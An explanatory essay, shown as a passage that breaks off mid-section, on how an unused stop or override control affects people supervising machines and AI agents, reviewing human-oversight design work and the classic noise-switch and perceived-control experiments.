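# How an available but unused stop or override control affects the people supervising a machine or AI system

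## What an unused stop control might change

People who supervise automated systems often have a stop button within reach that they have never pressed. The system might be a driverless shuttle on a fixed loop, a chemical plant, or an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step computer tasks by itself). It runs normally day after day while the person watches. Engineers call this work supervisory control, in which "humans oversee and intervene" (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026, *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*).

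A stop button has no effect on the machine until somebody presses it, but it may still affect the person supervising. Someone who knows they can halt a shuttle may be calmer than someone who can't, may let it run on harder routes, or may spend more time looking at their phone. These effects would have quite different consequences for safety, and the button's engineering doesn't determine which of them occur, if any.

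*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) divides oversight of a running AI system into monitoring, which means detecting failures, unsafe behaviour or biased outcomes, and intervening, for instance by overwriting a decision. A stop button is meant for intervening, but the same person does both jobs, so what they know about their power to intervene could easily change how they monitor.

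### Stop, override, veto and approval

Several devices give a person some power over an automated system, but they leave that person in rather different positions. For example, suppose a car is about to back itself into a parking space while its driver stands on the pavement holding the remote control.

A stop control is a button, switch or command that halts a system completely. When a driver presses it during automatic parking, the car brakes and the parking system shuts off. To park in that space, she has to start the procedure again. An override lets a person replace the system's action with their own without having to shut the system down. The driver steers the rear wheel away from the kerb, and the parking system continues from the new position. A veto lets a person cancel an action that the system will otherwise carry out. The remote shows the chosen space and a five-second countdown,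 and the car parks if the driver does nothing. An approval prompt is a request that a person must grant before the system acts, so the car stays where it is until the driver taps "yes".

A veto and an approval prompt can look almost identical on a screen, but if the person isn't paying attention, a system with a veto goes ahead, while one that needs approval does nothing. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999), a study of air traffic control, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, on which approval is level 5 and veto is level 6.

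*Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred automation that needs their explicit consent, most often citing control as the reason. Under high workload and time pressure, their preference moved towards automation that can start actions on its own. This is roughly what one would expect, since consent takes effort every time. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for systems that help people take their medicines. Confirmation can preserve oversight but may add effort in routine use, while full automation saves the effort but may make errors harder to notice.

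Stop controls, overrides and vetoes can go unused for years, which raises the question of how merely having them available affects supervisors. The question doesn't really arise for approval prompts, because the system waits for an answer to each one.

Thomas Herrmann, who studies information systems at Ruhr University Bochum, also distinguishes an emergency stop from a temporary intervention. The distinction goes back to Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, who defined an intervention as a user action that diverts a running automated system from its predefined behaviour. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, returns to the example of the parking car. If the driver sees preschoolers coming, she can pause the manoeuvre until they have passed, then let the car resume. If she sees that the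 car is going to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can park it herself this once. In both cases the system stays active in the background, ready to take over again. An emergency stop ends the process, and the system then needs a restart, which may be slow and awkward.

Herrmann uses trucks as an example of why this matters. Automatic emergency braking can react to a car that cuts in from a motorway slip road, and some drivers find this annoying enough to switch the system off. Some of them then forget to switch it back on. He proposes a button that suspends the braking system for a preset time, after which the system turns itself back on and signals that it has done so.

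He also argues that people avoid stopping a process when it is hard to restart, and instead let it run or find a workaround. He offers no experiment for this, and he concedes that intervention is difficult to study in a laboratory because people intervene in response to problems that are rare and can't be reproduced on demand. The argument is still plausible, and if it is right, an unused stop is hard to interpret. When an operator hasn't used the stop in a year, the log doesn't show whether she had no reason to or had several and decided each time that restarting wasn't worth the trouble.

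### What researchers measure

Vigilance is sustained attention to rare events. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, treats it as a capability to be aware of relevant, unpredictable changes, whether or not any occur. This makes a supervisor's vigilance hard to check, because if nothing has gone wrong for a year, there is no record of whether she would have caught a problem. Researchers therefore plant rare events in a task and measure how many of them people detect and how quickly. Detection tends to fall as a watch goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reported this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in 1948, and Sharpe ranks it among the most robust findings in research on attention.

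*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves one vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot engaged. Researchers usually measure trust by asking for a rating and reliance by logging what people do. The two often move together, but an operator may trust the automation and still not use it because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence that people would hand over more work.

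Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual error rate warrants. Measuring it requires a standard for how often people should look, not just a count of their glances, because someone who seldom checks a system that seldom fails may be dividing their attention sensibly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* builds such a standard for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. By this standard, participants with constant and highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently. However, the best checking pattern in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, which suggests that whether people are judged complacent depends a good deal on the penalties the modeller chooses.

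Perceived control is the belief that one can change or end a situation, whether or not that belief is true. Researchers can separate it from actual control by giving people a false instruction. In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025) gave most of their 168 participants electric shocks with bursts of noise. They told everyone who received the shocks that correct key presses would end them, but this was true for only one group. After every ninth trial, participants rated how much control they felt on a seven-point scale. The distinction matters for a stop button because an operator who has never pressed it has only a belief about what it does.

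### Three ways an unused control could act

An unused stop control could lower stress and so help people perform, and some evidence supports this. In *Sense of control buffers against stress*, Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one group of adults play a game of stopping a spinning wheel, designed to make them feel highly in control, while another group watched relaxing videos. Both groups then faced a stressor, which for some was the prospect of a standard social stress test. Stress ratings rose by about 8 points less in the group that played the game. There is also a hint of a benefit to performance, as *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience Those Events* cites older experiments in which people who felt in control of a stressor did better afterwards at puzzles and proofreading.

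If an unused stop works in this way, people who have one should report less stress and detect at least as many failures as people who don't. A dummy button should work just as well if people believe it is real. But the participants in the wheel game repeatedly used their control and saw it work, so their results may not apply to someone who has never touched the button. Long, quiet watches are also more often dull than frightening, and being calmer may not make someone better at a dull task. The button could also cause stress. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to halt AI agents, points out that oversight rules tend to push liability onto the frontline human, who takes the blame without really having control. A person in that position might well prefer not to have the button.

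The control might also raise trust, and people with more trust might delegate more. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes trust in a robot as a sense of virtual control over it. The paper borrows a quantity called empowerment, roughly the amount of influence an agent has over what it senses, which depends on what the agent can do rather than what it does. By that measure, a stop button would add as much empowerment unused as used. But the paper also treats interactive feedback as necessary for extending one's control to a machine, and a button that nobody has pressed gives no feedback. The theory, which the paper does not test with an experiment, can therefore support either the view that an unused button raises trust or the view that it doesn't.

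A stop button could also increase delegation without changing trust, by making a failure look less serious. In the model of *Trust Us*, people's intention to rely on a system depends on how they weigh their trust in it against the risk they perceive. The driver might think no better of the parking system than before but let it try a tighter space. Whether the control raises trust or lowers perceived risk, people who have it should hand over more tasks, or riskier ones, or leave the system alone for longer. Trust ratings should rise only if trust has changed, so an experimenter who collected nothing else would miss an effect that came from lower perceived risk.

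Finally, people might watch less because they know they can stop the system. If so, they would check less often, detect fewer failures and respond more slowly for the same amount of delegated work. These effects should be clearest in busy jobs, since *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

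I̶t is less obvious than it sounds that a remedy should have this effect.

A stop button can prevent harm only if the supervisor notices the problem. Spotting a failure early is of little use without a way to stop it, so a careful supervisor should watch more closely once she has a button. Supervisors would watch less only if they treated the button as a substitute for attention, perhaps by assuming that they would notice anything serious in time. They may well do this, but the claim needs evidence.

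More than one of these effects could occur in the same person, and they could partly cancel out. To separate them, researchers need to compare the same task with and without an unused stop control, and measure stress, delegation and detection separately. Few studies have made that comparison.

### How much protection a stop gives

For a stop control to prevent a harm, three things have to go right in sequence:

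P(hazard stopped) = P(noticed) × P(acted on in time) × P(control works)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step succeeding. P(acted on in time) is the chance that a person who has noticed the hazard uses the control soon enough, and P(control works) is the chance that the control then works as intended. Because the terms are multiplied, the product cannot be higher than the lowest of the three.

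The middle term depends partly on a trade-off Dekker and Woods describe between gathering more evidence and intervening in time. A supervisor who waits judges the situation more accurately, but the situation may get worse until intervention is difficult or impossible. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors didn't know how intervening manually would interfere with the automatic corrections and often let anomalies escalate. A costly restart of the kind Herrmann describes would also lower the middle term.

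The last term may also be less than 1, because stop controls can fail, including those on AI agents. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down despite the pilots' persistent efforts to override it.

Some invented numbers show how the terms interact with delegation. Suppose one delegated action in 100 is hazardous, and every hazardous action that nobody stops causes one harm. A supervisor notices half of the hazards, acts in time on 80% of those, and has a control that always works. The chance of stopping a hazard is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.4. Expected harms equal the number of delegated actions, times 0.01, times the chance that a hazard is not stopped.

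| Situation | Delegated actions | Chance of stopping a hazard | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Control always works | 100 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Control always works, more delegation | 300 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Control works half the time, more delegation | 300 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

If people delegate 100 actions with or without the control, it prevents 40% of the expected harm. If having the control leads them to delegate 300 actions, they can expect more harm than from 100 actions without it. The break-even point is 1/(1 − 0.4) times the original delegation, or about 167 actions. If the control works only half the time, it prevents 20% of the expected harm, and the break-even point falls to 125 actions.

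Watching less has a milder effect in this arithmetic. If the supervisor delegates 100 actions and notices only a quarter of the hazards, expected harms rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If she stops watching altogether, they reach 1.0, the same as with no control. Inattention can therefore cancel the button's benefit but can't raise expected harms above that level, assuming a supervisor without a button can do nothing about the hazards she sees. In practice she might shout or make a phone call, in which case a button that made her stop watching could leave things worse than having no button.

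Delegating 300 actions may still be the right choice despite the total harm of 1.8. Harm per action is lower than with no control (0.006 against 0.01), and the extra 200 actions presumably have some benefit. If people would otherwise have done them by hand, they would have made mistakes too. However, people probably delegate the safest work first, so the hazard rate may rise as they delegate more. The formula also leaves out the harm from stopping a system that was working properly, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a working definition of effective human oversight, counts the risks that human intervention introduces among those that oversight should reduce.

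People decide how much to delegate based on how well they believe the stop control works, but the harm depends on its actual reliability. Someone who has never used the control can hold that belief for years without testing it. A supervisor in the situation described in the last row of the table may therefore think she is in the one described in the row above.

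## The noise button experiments

The best-known evidence that a control can help people who never use it comes from experiments on noise. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer studied how people cope with the noise, crowding and traffic of cities. They gave some participants a switch that would end a loud, unpleasant noise but encouraged them not to press it. These participants left the switch alone, and afterwards they did better on several tasks than people who had heard the same noise without a switch.

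Glass and Singer published the first of these results with their colleague Friedman in 1969, and a fuller account in their book *Urban Stress* in 1972. They summarized about two dozen experiments in the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973).

### What the noise did

The noise was a tape of two people speaking Spanish, one person speaking Armenian, a mimeograph machine, a desk calculator and a typewriter, all playing at once so that nobody could pick out any single sound. Glass and Singer played it at up to 108 dBA, about as loud as a chainsaw, and also used a soft version at 56 dBA, closer to ordinary conversation. In the most stressful condition, bursts of noise came at irregular times during a session of about 24 minutes, while participants worked on fairly dull tasks such as comparing numbers.

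People got used to the noise quickly. In one comparison, 18 people heard loud noise, 20 heard soft noise and 10 worked in quiet. Between the first and second parts of a number test, average errors fell from 3.28 to 1.43 in the loud-noise group, from 3.30 to 1.82 in the soft-noise group and from 2.80 to 2.60 in the quiet group. The people in loud noise therefore ended up making fewer errors than the people in quiet. Successive bursts of noise also triggered less and less stress sweating (measured by skin conductance), muscle tension in the neck and narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers.

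Glass and Singer found two exceptions. Noise did hurt performance when people were already overloaded, for instance by having to do two tasks at once. It also hurt performance on vigilance tasks, such as monitoring a series of dials.

Most of the harm appeared after the noise had stopped. People who had heard unpredictable noise were worse at finding errors in a text and gave up sooner on difficult puzzles. They also did worse on a task in which they had to suppress a competing response. Even people who had heard soft noise at unpredictable times gave up on the puzzles sooner than people who had heard loud noise at predictable times.

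Much of the later evidence depends on the puzzles, in which participants had to trace every line of a diagram without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. They didn't know that this was impossible for some of the diagrams. The researchers counted how many attempts people made before moving on, and treated a low count as a sign of low tolerance for frustration. This is a slightly odd measure of performance, since giving up early on an impossible puzzle is arguably the better decision. Proofreading is easier to interpret, because missing a spelling mistake is plainly worse than finding it.

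### What the switch did

In the switch experiments, everyone heard the same noise, but one group had a switch that could end it. Nobody used the switch, yet that group showed what Glass and Singer, in the EPA volume, call minimal after-effects. The group with the switch also made appreciably more attempts at the puzzles than the group without. Perlmuter and Monty (1978) report in *The Importance of Perceived Control*, a review of experiments on people and animals, that the group without control was also worse at proofreading.

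None of the participants pressed the switch that would have ended the unpleasant noise, because the experimenters had asked them not to. According to Perlmuter and Monty, the experimenters explained that they were measuring how the participants' bodies adapted to the noise. A later replication used a gentler request, in which participants were told that they could end the noise at any point, that the experimenter would prefer them not to, and that the choice was entirely theirs.

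Without a request to avoid pressing the switch, some people would press it and hear less noise, and any benefit might then come from the quiet. But the request also means that people with the switch have in effect agreed to put up with the noise as a favour to the experimenter, while people without a switch have had the noise imposed on them. Someone who has chosen to endure something may well feel better about it afterwards, so the benefit might come from choosing rather than from having a way out. The basic comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

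There is no sign that the switch helped anyone while the noise was on. Perlmuter and Monty note that both groups adapted physiologically to the same degree, and since most people adapted to the noise, a switch could prevent little harm at that stage.

In the experiments, the noise was a jumble of voices and office machines, and participants proofread after it had stopped. Popular accounts often get these details wrong. *Will's World Control* (Squash Magazine, 2011), a typical example, describes Yale students proofreading a document while a recording of a jet aircraft plays in the next room. In its version, the students who can't turn off the noise proofread more slowly and make more mistakes than those who can, although almost nobody with a switch presses it.

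The timing of the benefit matters because the columnist argues that letting squash players appeal against a referee's call would probably raise the level of play, even if they never appealed. The experiments would better support this if control improved performance under stress. If the benefit comes only afterwards, they support a narrower conclusion, perhaps that a bad call would leave players less worn out after the match. People who cite the noise experiments in favour of stop buttons could easily make the same mistake.

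### Later experiments

The closest replication with a full published account is Klein, Faraday and colleagues' *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (2004). They recruited 29 men and 33 women through newspaper advertisements and randomly assigned them to noise with perceived control, noise without it, or no noise, with about ten men and eleven women in each group. The noise groups heard one burst at an unpredictable point in each minute for 25 minutes. Each burst lasted 3 to 21 seconds, at 103 to 108 dBA.

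Every participant sat next to the same button, which would have stopped the noise, but the experimenters explained it only to the perceived-control group. None of the others asked what it was for, and none of the people who knew about it pressed it. The groups with noise therefore differed only in what the experimenters had told them. A questionnaire at the end confirmed that people in the perceived-control group believed more strongly that they could turn off the noise, and that everyone in the other noise group believed they had no way of signalling for it to stop.

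During the noise, participants worked through 525 arithmetic and comparison problems. Women got about 427 right on average whether or not they knew about the button. Men averaged 401 if they knew about it and 395 if they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Blood pressure and heart rate during the noise didn't differ significantly between the groups either. On this point, the replication's results match Glass and Singer's but not those of the squash version.

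About 13 minutes after the noise ended, the participants started on the tracing puzzles. Women without perceived control gave up sooner than women with it. Women with perceived control persisted about as long as women who had heard no noise. Glass and Singer would have predicted both results. Among men, though, perceived control made no difference, and both noise groups persisted longer than men who had worked in quiet.

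The men's result doesn't test the button very well, because noise didn't reduce their persistence and so there was no harm for perceived control to undo. It therefore doesn't show that the button works only for women. With around ten people in each group, the difference between men and women could also be partly luck. Glass and Singer had found after-effects of unpredictable noise in both male and female students, so the older work gives no strong reason to expect men to be immune.

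The blood pressure readings after the noise are also a little puzzling. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was lower in the perceived-control group than in the group without control, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It was also lower than in the group that had heard no noise, and that difference was significant. If the button only protected people from the noise, their pressure should have been no lower than that of people who hadn't heard any. Klein and colleagues suggest that explicitly telling people they have control may itself lower cardiovascular reactivity. That may be right, but it would be a different effect from the one Glass and Singer described.

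In *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, Collins, Baum and Singer tested what happens when people actually use their control. They exposed participants to 18 bursts of 95 dBA noise over 21 minutes, each lasting 8 seconds. In some conditions, they paired the noise with a strobe light flashing two feet from participants' heads. Participants with control learned a sequence of keys that would end a burst, and had to enter it again each time. Some could end the noise but not the light, which the researchers called partial control. The researchers told participants without control that some sequence would work, but none did.

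Afterwards everyone proofread a text for five minutes, then spent as long as they liked trying to predict the next letter in a series.

| Condition | Errors found in proofreading | Time spent on letter series |
|---|---|---|
| No noise or light | 64.9% | not reported |
| One stressor, control | 65.5% | 176 seconds |
| One stressor, no control | 56.0% | about 104 seconds |
| Two stressors, full control | 53.6% | 153 seconds |
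| Two stressors, control of noise only | 46.7% | 120 seconds |
| Two stressors, no control | 41.9% | 67 seconds |

With one stressor, people who had control proofread as well as people who had faced no stressor. With two stressors, control improved proofreading, but not to that level. Adrenaline in the urine also rose more in people without control than in people with full control.

Collins and colleagues report the same pair of average times and the same test statistic for two different comparisons on the letter task, so one of the two must be an error. Their other averages imply the 104 seconds given in the table. Their statistics for partial control are also hard to believe, since they report far more certainty for a gap of about 5 percentage points in proofreading than for a gap of about 11 points elsewhere in the same study. The general pattern is probably sound, but relying on the partial-control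 result would be unwise.

A difference in design also makes the comparison with an unused button less direct. The participants without control spent the session trying key sequences that never worked, so either the repeated failure or the noise could have put them off the next task. Glass and Singer's participants without a switch had only the noise to deal with.

In *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977) compared control over starting a noise, control over ending it, and control over both. They concluded that the more control people had, the better. However, a person who decides when a noise starts also knows when it is coming, and Glass and Singer had already shown that predictable noise does less damage. Some of the benefit of control in this experiment may therefore have come from predictability.

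In a 1980 review of the experiments, the psychologist Sheldon Cohen found that many kinds of unpredictable and uncontrollable stressors, including electric shock and dealing with a bureaucracy, had after-effects, both in laboratories and in everyday settings. People also tended to be less sensitive towards others afterwards. Giving people more control over the stressor, or making it more predictable, reduced the after-effects on performance. Cohen also found that a demanding task could produce similar after-effects by itself, which is important for explaining them.

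Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that uncontrollable stress has after-effects and that control reduces them. The evidence that control reduces them even when nobody uses it is weaker. It comes mainly from Glass and Singer's own experiments and a small replication in which the effect on persistence appeared only in women.

### Recent work on control and stress

More recent studies have mostly measured how stressed or frustrated people feel, rather than how well they work afterwards. *Sense of control and noise sensitivity affect frustration from interfering noise* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports two online studies with 193 people in all. Participants tried to understand speech through background noise that was 2 to 10 decibels louder than the speech, and the researchers varied how much control participants felt they had over the noise level. A greater sense of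 control went with less frustration, but the effect was small, and in the second study it appeared only when the noise was relatively low.

If that holds more generally, a sense of control may not help most when conditions are worst. But these studies don't contradict the original experiments, because frustration with a listening task is different from giving up on a puzzle 15 minutes later.

Fielder and colleagues found the same sort of link in larger samples with their wheel-stopping game. They varied how hard the wheel was to stop and how controllable it was. Among 473 people in one study and 201 in another, those who felt more in control reported less stress, even after the researchers adjusted for how difficult people found the task (coefficients of −0.13 and −0.33). The link could partly run the other way, since people who are calm for some other reason may feel more in control. The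 comparison with relaxing videos avoids that problem but, like these studies, it concerns control that people used.

The same is true of much of the older research. Perlmuter and Monty describe students who chose the order in which they would take a series of tests, and whose palms sweated less than those of students who had no choice. They also describe men in a shock-avoidance experiment whose blood pressure was lower when they chose their own rest periods. Both the students and the men made real choices. In another experiment they describe, rats developed more ulcers when they had no apparent control over electric shocks. A statistical analysis of patients with chronic pain found that feeling helpless was closely associated with being in pain, though severe pain could make anyone feel helpless.

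The finding that control is good for people under stress has held up reasonably well, but most of the evidence concerns control that people use. Little recent work has tested the unusual case of a button that nobody presses.

### Why would an unused button help?

Glass and Singer's own explanation was helplessness. In their view, people who can neither stop nor predict a noise come to see themselves as powerless and stop trying to influence it, and this attitude lowers their motivation on the next task. They thought people with a switch see themselves as in control and so stay motivated.

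The idea draws heavily on experiments on dogs by the psychologist Martin Seligman and his colleagues. Some dogs could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while others had no way to stop it. When the researchers later put both groups in a box where they could easily escape the shock, the dogs that had lacked control failed to learn to escape. They had apparently learned that nothing they did made any difference.

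Experiments on people found something similar. Hiroto (1974) compared people who could actually end a noise with a button with people who could not escape it. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave students either inescapable tones or insoluble problems, then tested them on escaping noise or solving anagrams. Both experiences impaired later performance, and the impairment carried over from one kind of task to the other. The helplessness account depends on this carryover, because Glass and Singer's noise affected tasks unrelated to noise.

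Glass had also begun testing the account more directly. In the EPA volume, he and Singer mention two experiments with David Krantz in which making people helpless lowered their motivation on a different task. The results were preliminary, but the effect appeared at both 105 and 75 dBA, so it didn't seem to require extreme noise.

Still, the helplessness account doesn't fit the noise button experiments perfectly. The dogs and the students with insoluble problems learned that their actions were useless. Glass and Singer's participants without a switch might also have felt helpless, but they can't have learned it in the same way, because they had no apparent means of stopping the noise and so nothing to try. Klein's male participants are also hard to reconcile with the account, since they persisted longer after uncontrollable noise than after quiet. And if a demanding task can produce after-effects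 by itself, as Cohen found, then after-effects don't require a stressor that people are powerless to stop.

Another explanation is that the button lets a person set a maximum on how much they will have to suffer. Psychologists sometimes call this the minimax hypothesis. Someone who hears a painful burst with a button beside her knows that she can end the session's noise if it becomes unbearable. Without the button, she would have to wonder whether the next burst will be worse.

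This explanation fits an unused button very well, because a guarantee is valuable even if it is never used. It also explains why people might not press the button, since a tolerable noise is easier to bear when they know they can stop it later. But on the most natural reading, it predicts that people with a button should be calmer during the noise, when the worry is greatest. Neither Glass and Singer nor Klein and colleagues found this in their physiological measures. It may be that everyone adapts to the noise so well that no difference can show up, and that the worry affects them only later, but this makes the explanation harder to test.

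Two of the other experiments also count against the idea that control helps only by guaranteeing that people can end the noise. Sherrod and colleagues found that more control was better, but being able to start the noise as well as end it should add nothing if only the guarantee mattered. In the second study by Francis and colleagues, control reduced frustration only when the noise was quieter, although a guarantee should help most when the noise is worst. Neither result is decisive, because starting the noise makes it predictable, and the online participants may have felt that no control available to them would make the louder noise tolerable.

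It may also be that control has benefits even when there is nothing unpleasant to avoid. Perlmuter and Monty had people memorise twelve pairs of words, and let some of them choose which words went together. People who chose all twelve pairs recalled an average of 8.90 by the fourth trial, against 7.15 for people who chose none. Those who chose only the first three pairs did nearly as well, at 7.95, while those who chose the last three managed just 6.80. The researchers concluded that an early choice raises people's general motivation, which then helps them with material they didn't choose. (Taking the choice away after people had made it had the opposite effect.)

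A guarantee against suffering can't explain that, since nobody was suffering. A boost to motivation would also fit the button's benefits appearing on later tasks. But this explanation doesn't fit all the results. People who chose six pairs scattered through the list ended up at 6.90, slightly below those who had no choice. They had also all made an actual choice, which raises the same problem as Glass and Singer's request. The participants with a switch also had a choice, and they may have benefited from deciding to put up with the noise.

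Fatigue is another possible explanation. Ignoring an unpredictable noise takes effort, and people who have done it for 25 minutes may have less left for proofreading. This fits the after-effects of demanding tasks and explains why they would appear later, once people are tired. Explaining the button's effect takes a further assumption, perhaps that people who know they can stop the noise spend less effort bracing for the next burst. If so, they should also have more attention to spare during the noise, which might show up on a harder task than comparing numbers.

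Cohen concluded that after-effects have many causes and that no single theory accounts for all of them. For the unused button, helplessness and the guarantee both remain plausible explanations, but the experiments don't clearly separate either from the effect of agreeing to endure the noise. Researchers could test this fairly simply by telling one group that a button will end the noise and asking a second group, who have no button, whether they are willing to put up with it. If the second group did just as well afterwards, the benefit would seem to come from consent.

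### From noise to supervision

The noise button was a fairly literal stop control that went unused, so it is natural to compare the person holding it with someone supervising a machine, but their tasks are very different. The button in the experiments would have stopped a noise that bothered the person holding it, whereas a supervisor's button stops a machine that may be about to harm somebody else. The supervisor may feel comfortable right up to the moment she should press it.

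The participants didn't have to watch for the 108 dBA noise or judge whether it was unpleasant. In the terms used earlier, P(noticed) was practically 1. They could also press the button whenever they liked, and waiting only meant hearing more noise. For a supervisor, the hard parts are noticing a fault and acting in time, and a button that made her calmer might not help with either.

The experiments give no direct evidence on whether an unused button helps people who monitor a machine. Their participants were busy, with a new slide of problems every ten seconds in Klein's version, and none of them were responsible for catching rare faults. Glass and Singer did find that noise impairs people who monitor dials, but that finding compares noisy conditions with quiet ones, not people who have a button with people who don't. When researchers compared people with and without a button during the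 noise, on ordinary clerical tasks, they found that the button gave no benefit.

The participants also had no machine to trust or delegate more work to, so the experiments can't show whether an unused control leads people to take more risks. The sessions lasted less than half an hour, but a supervisor may sit beside the same button for years and might stop thinking about it.

The after-effect carries over most directly to supervising a machine. Suppose an operator spends a morning with alarms that sound at random and mostly mean nothing. If she knows she could stop the system producing them, she might be less worn down by lunchtime and better at checking the maintenance log in the afternoon. That would be useful, but it wouldn't mean she was also better at catching a real fault among the morning's alarms.

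## Experiments in which control did not help or was taken away

A supervisor on a quiet watch has no loud noise to escape, so she might benefit less from a control than the people in the noise experiments did. An experiment on office lighting comes fairly close to testing this, and the people who had the control did worse.

### A choice of desk lamps

*Personal Control over Workplace Lighting* (Veitch, 1991) adapted Glass and Singer's instruction about the noise switch. Veitch furnished a windowless laboratory as a shared office with three equally bright desks. One had only overhead fluorescent light, and the other two also had a desk lamp, either incandescent or compact fluorescent. Students tried each desk, rated its lighting, and then worked at one desk for the rest of a two-hour session.

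The experimenter told some students that she would prefer them to sit at a particular desk, but that the choice was theirs and they could move if they really wanted different lighting. She simply asked others to sit at a particular desk. In both cases, half the students got the lighting they had liked best and half got the lighting they had liked least. A fifth group rated the lighting only at the end, which let Veitch check whether rating it beforehand affected the results.

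Everyone then did brain-teasers, arithmetic and a grammar exercise, and listed unusual uses for everyday objects such as a coat hanger. Veitch standardised the four scores and added them, so the average student scored 0. She also used the same kind of impossible tracing puzzles as Glass and Singer. Each group had 36 students.

| Group | Felt control over lighting (0 to 4) | Combined task score | Attempts at impossible puzzles |
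|---|---|---|---|
| Could move, favourite lighting | 3.33 | −0.40 | 15.56 |
| Could move, least favourite lighting | 1.60 | −0.98 | 14.31 |
| No offer, favourite lighting | 1.90 | 0.55 | 14.58 |
| No offer, least favourite lighting | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13.33 |
| Rated lighting at the end | 1.63 | 0.38 | 15.39 |

The offer made students feel more in control of the lighting, but those who could move scored about half a standard deviation lower on the tasks than those who had no offer. The students who rated the lighting at the end scored about as well as those with no offer, which suggests that the offer itself lowered scores.

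Feeling in control doesn't seem to have lowered the scores. Students who had their favourite lighting and no offer to move felt slightly more in control than students who could have left a desk they disliked, yet they scored much higher.

Veitch attributes this result to the decision that the offer forced on students. They would have had to defy the experimenter to use it, and agreeing not to use it may also have been a burden. She adds that they had little to gain because lighting was only mildly important to them. This is plausible, but Glass and Singer's participants had agreed to much the same request and did better afterwards. Perhaps they felt the same burden, but the relief of having a way out of the noise outweighed it. If so, a stop control might affect someone supervising a machine in dull, comfortable conditions more like the lighting control than the noise switch.

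The results are weak evidence for the size of the effect. Of the four tasks, only listing unusual uses showed a significant difference by itself, and Veitch and Gifford (1996), in *Choice, Perceived Control, and Performance Decrements in the Physical Environment*, limit their claim accordingly. About 41% of the students also seem to have guessed something about what Veitch was testing. When she excluded them, the difference was no longer significant, although the smaller sample alone makes that more likely.

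Five students moved, all from desks with their least favourite lighting. Veitch replaced them in the analysis, but this can't explain the poor scores of the students who could move, because those five scored even lower, at −2.22.

The offer made no clear difference to how long students persisted with the impossible puzzles. This experiment had no noise, so there may have been no after-effects to prevent. But according to *Reward Salience and Choice in a Controlling Context*, a laboratory study of choice and motivation, null and negative results come mainly from studies of whether a choice in one task affects effort and persistence in the next. The benefit of the noise switch also appeared in a later task, so it may be less general than it looks.

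*The downside of choice* describes an experiment in which people searched for a letter T among letter Ls. Some of them first chose between three versions of the task, not knowing that all three were the same. They enjoyed the search more than people who had no choice, but they were slower and less efficient. Searching a display is much more like a supervisor's work than thinking up uses for a coat hanger is.

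Veitch also cites a 1989 study by Paciuk of how satisfied people were with the temperature. People who felt able to adjust it were more satisfied, while those who adjusted it more often were less satisfied. Paciuk concluded that people like being able to change their surroundings but don't like having to. People may also adjust the temperature more often because they are already too hot or too cold.

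### Taking a choice back

Perlmuter and Monty's word-learning experiments showed that people remember word pairs better when they have chosen some of the pairs themselves. In 1974, they and Cross tested what happens when the choice is ignored. People chose a partner for each word on a list, but then had to learn the same words with partners that had not been among the options. A comparison group learned these new pairs without having chosen anything.

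The people who had chosen learned the new pairs more slowly than the comparison group, and the difference was significant at the 5% level. When the researchers later let them learn the partners they had originally picked, they did no better than the comparison group, so the usual benefit of choosing had disappeared too. Each group had at least 20 people.

Perlmuter and Monty attribute this to frustration. In their account, choosing raises motivation, and losing the choice raises it so far that it hinders learning. A simpler explanation is interference, since someone who has just chosen to pair "storm" with "table" may find it harder to learn to pair it with "carpet".

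A second experiment makes it less likely that interference is the whole explanation. When the researchers waited 24 hours before changing the words, the people who had chosen did better than people who had never chosen. Forgetting their original choices would explain why the harm faded, but not why they did better. Perlmuter and Monty think that the potential for frustration wears off within a day while the extra motivation lasts longer.

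Not getting one's choice seems to do little harm if one never expected to get it. In a 1975 experiment by their student Bailey, people knew from the start that somebody had already chosen the word list. Bailey asked them which words they would have chosen and then gave them different ones. They still learned better than people who hadn't been asked.

These experiments are small, however, and the benefit of choosing doesn't always appear. *The effects of the relinquishment of choice and perception of control* (1978), a thesis from the university where Perlmuter worked, did not find the predicted difference in learning between people who chose and people who didn't.

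Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976), in *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, compared rhesus monkeys in four conditions: control over loud noise, no control over it, loss of control, and no noise. They measured cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress.

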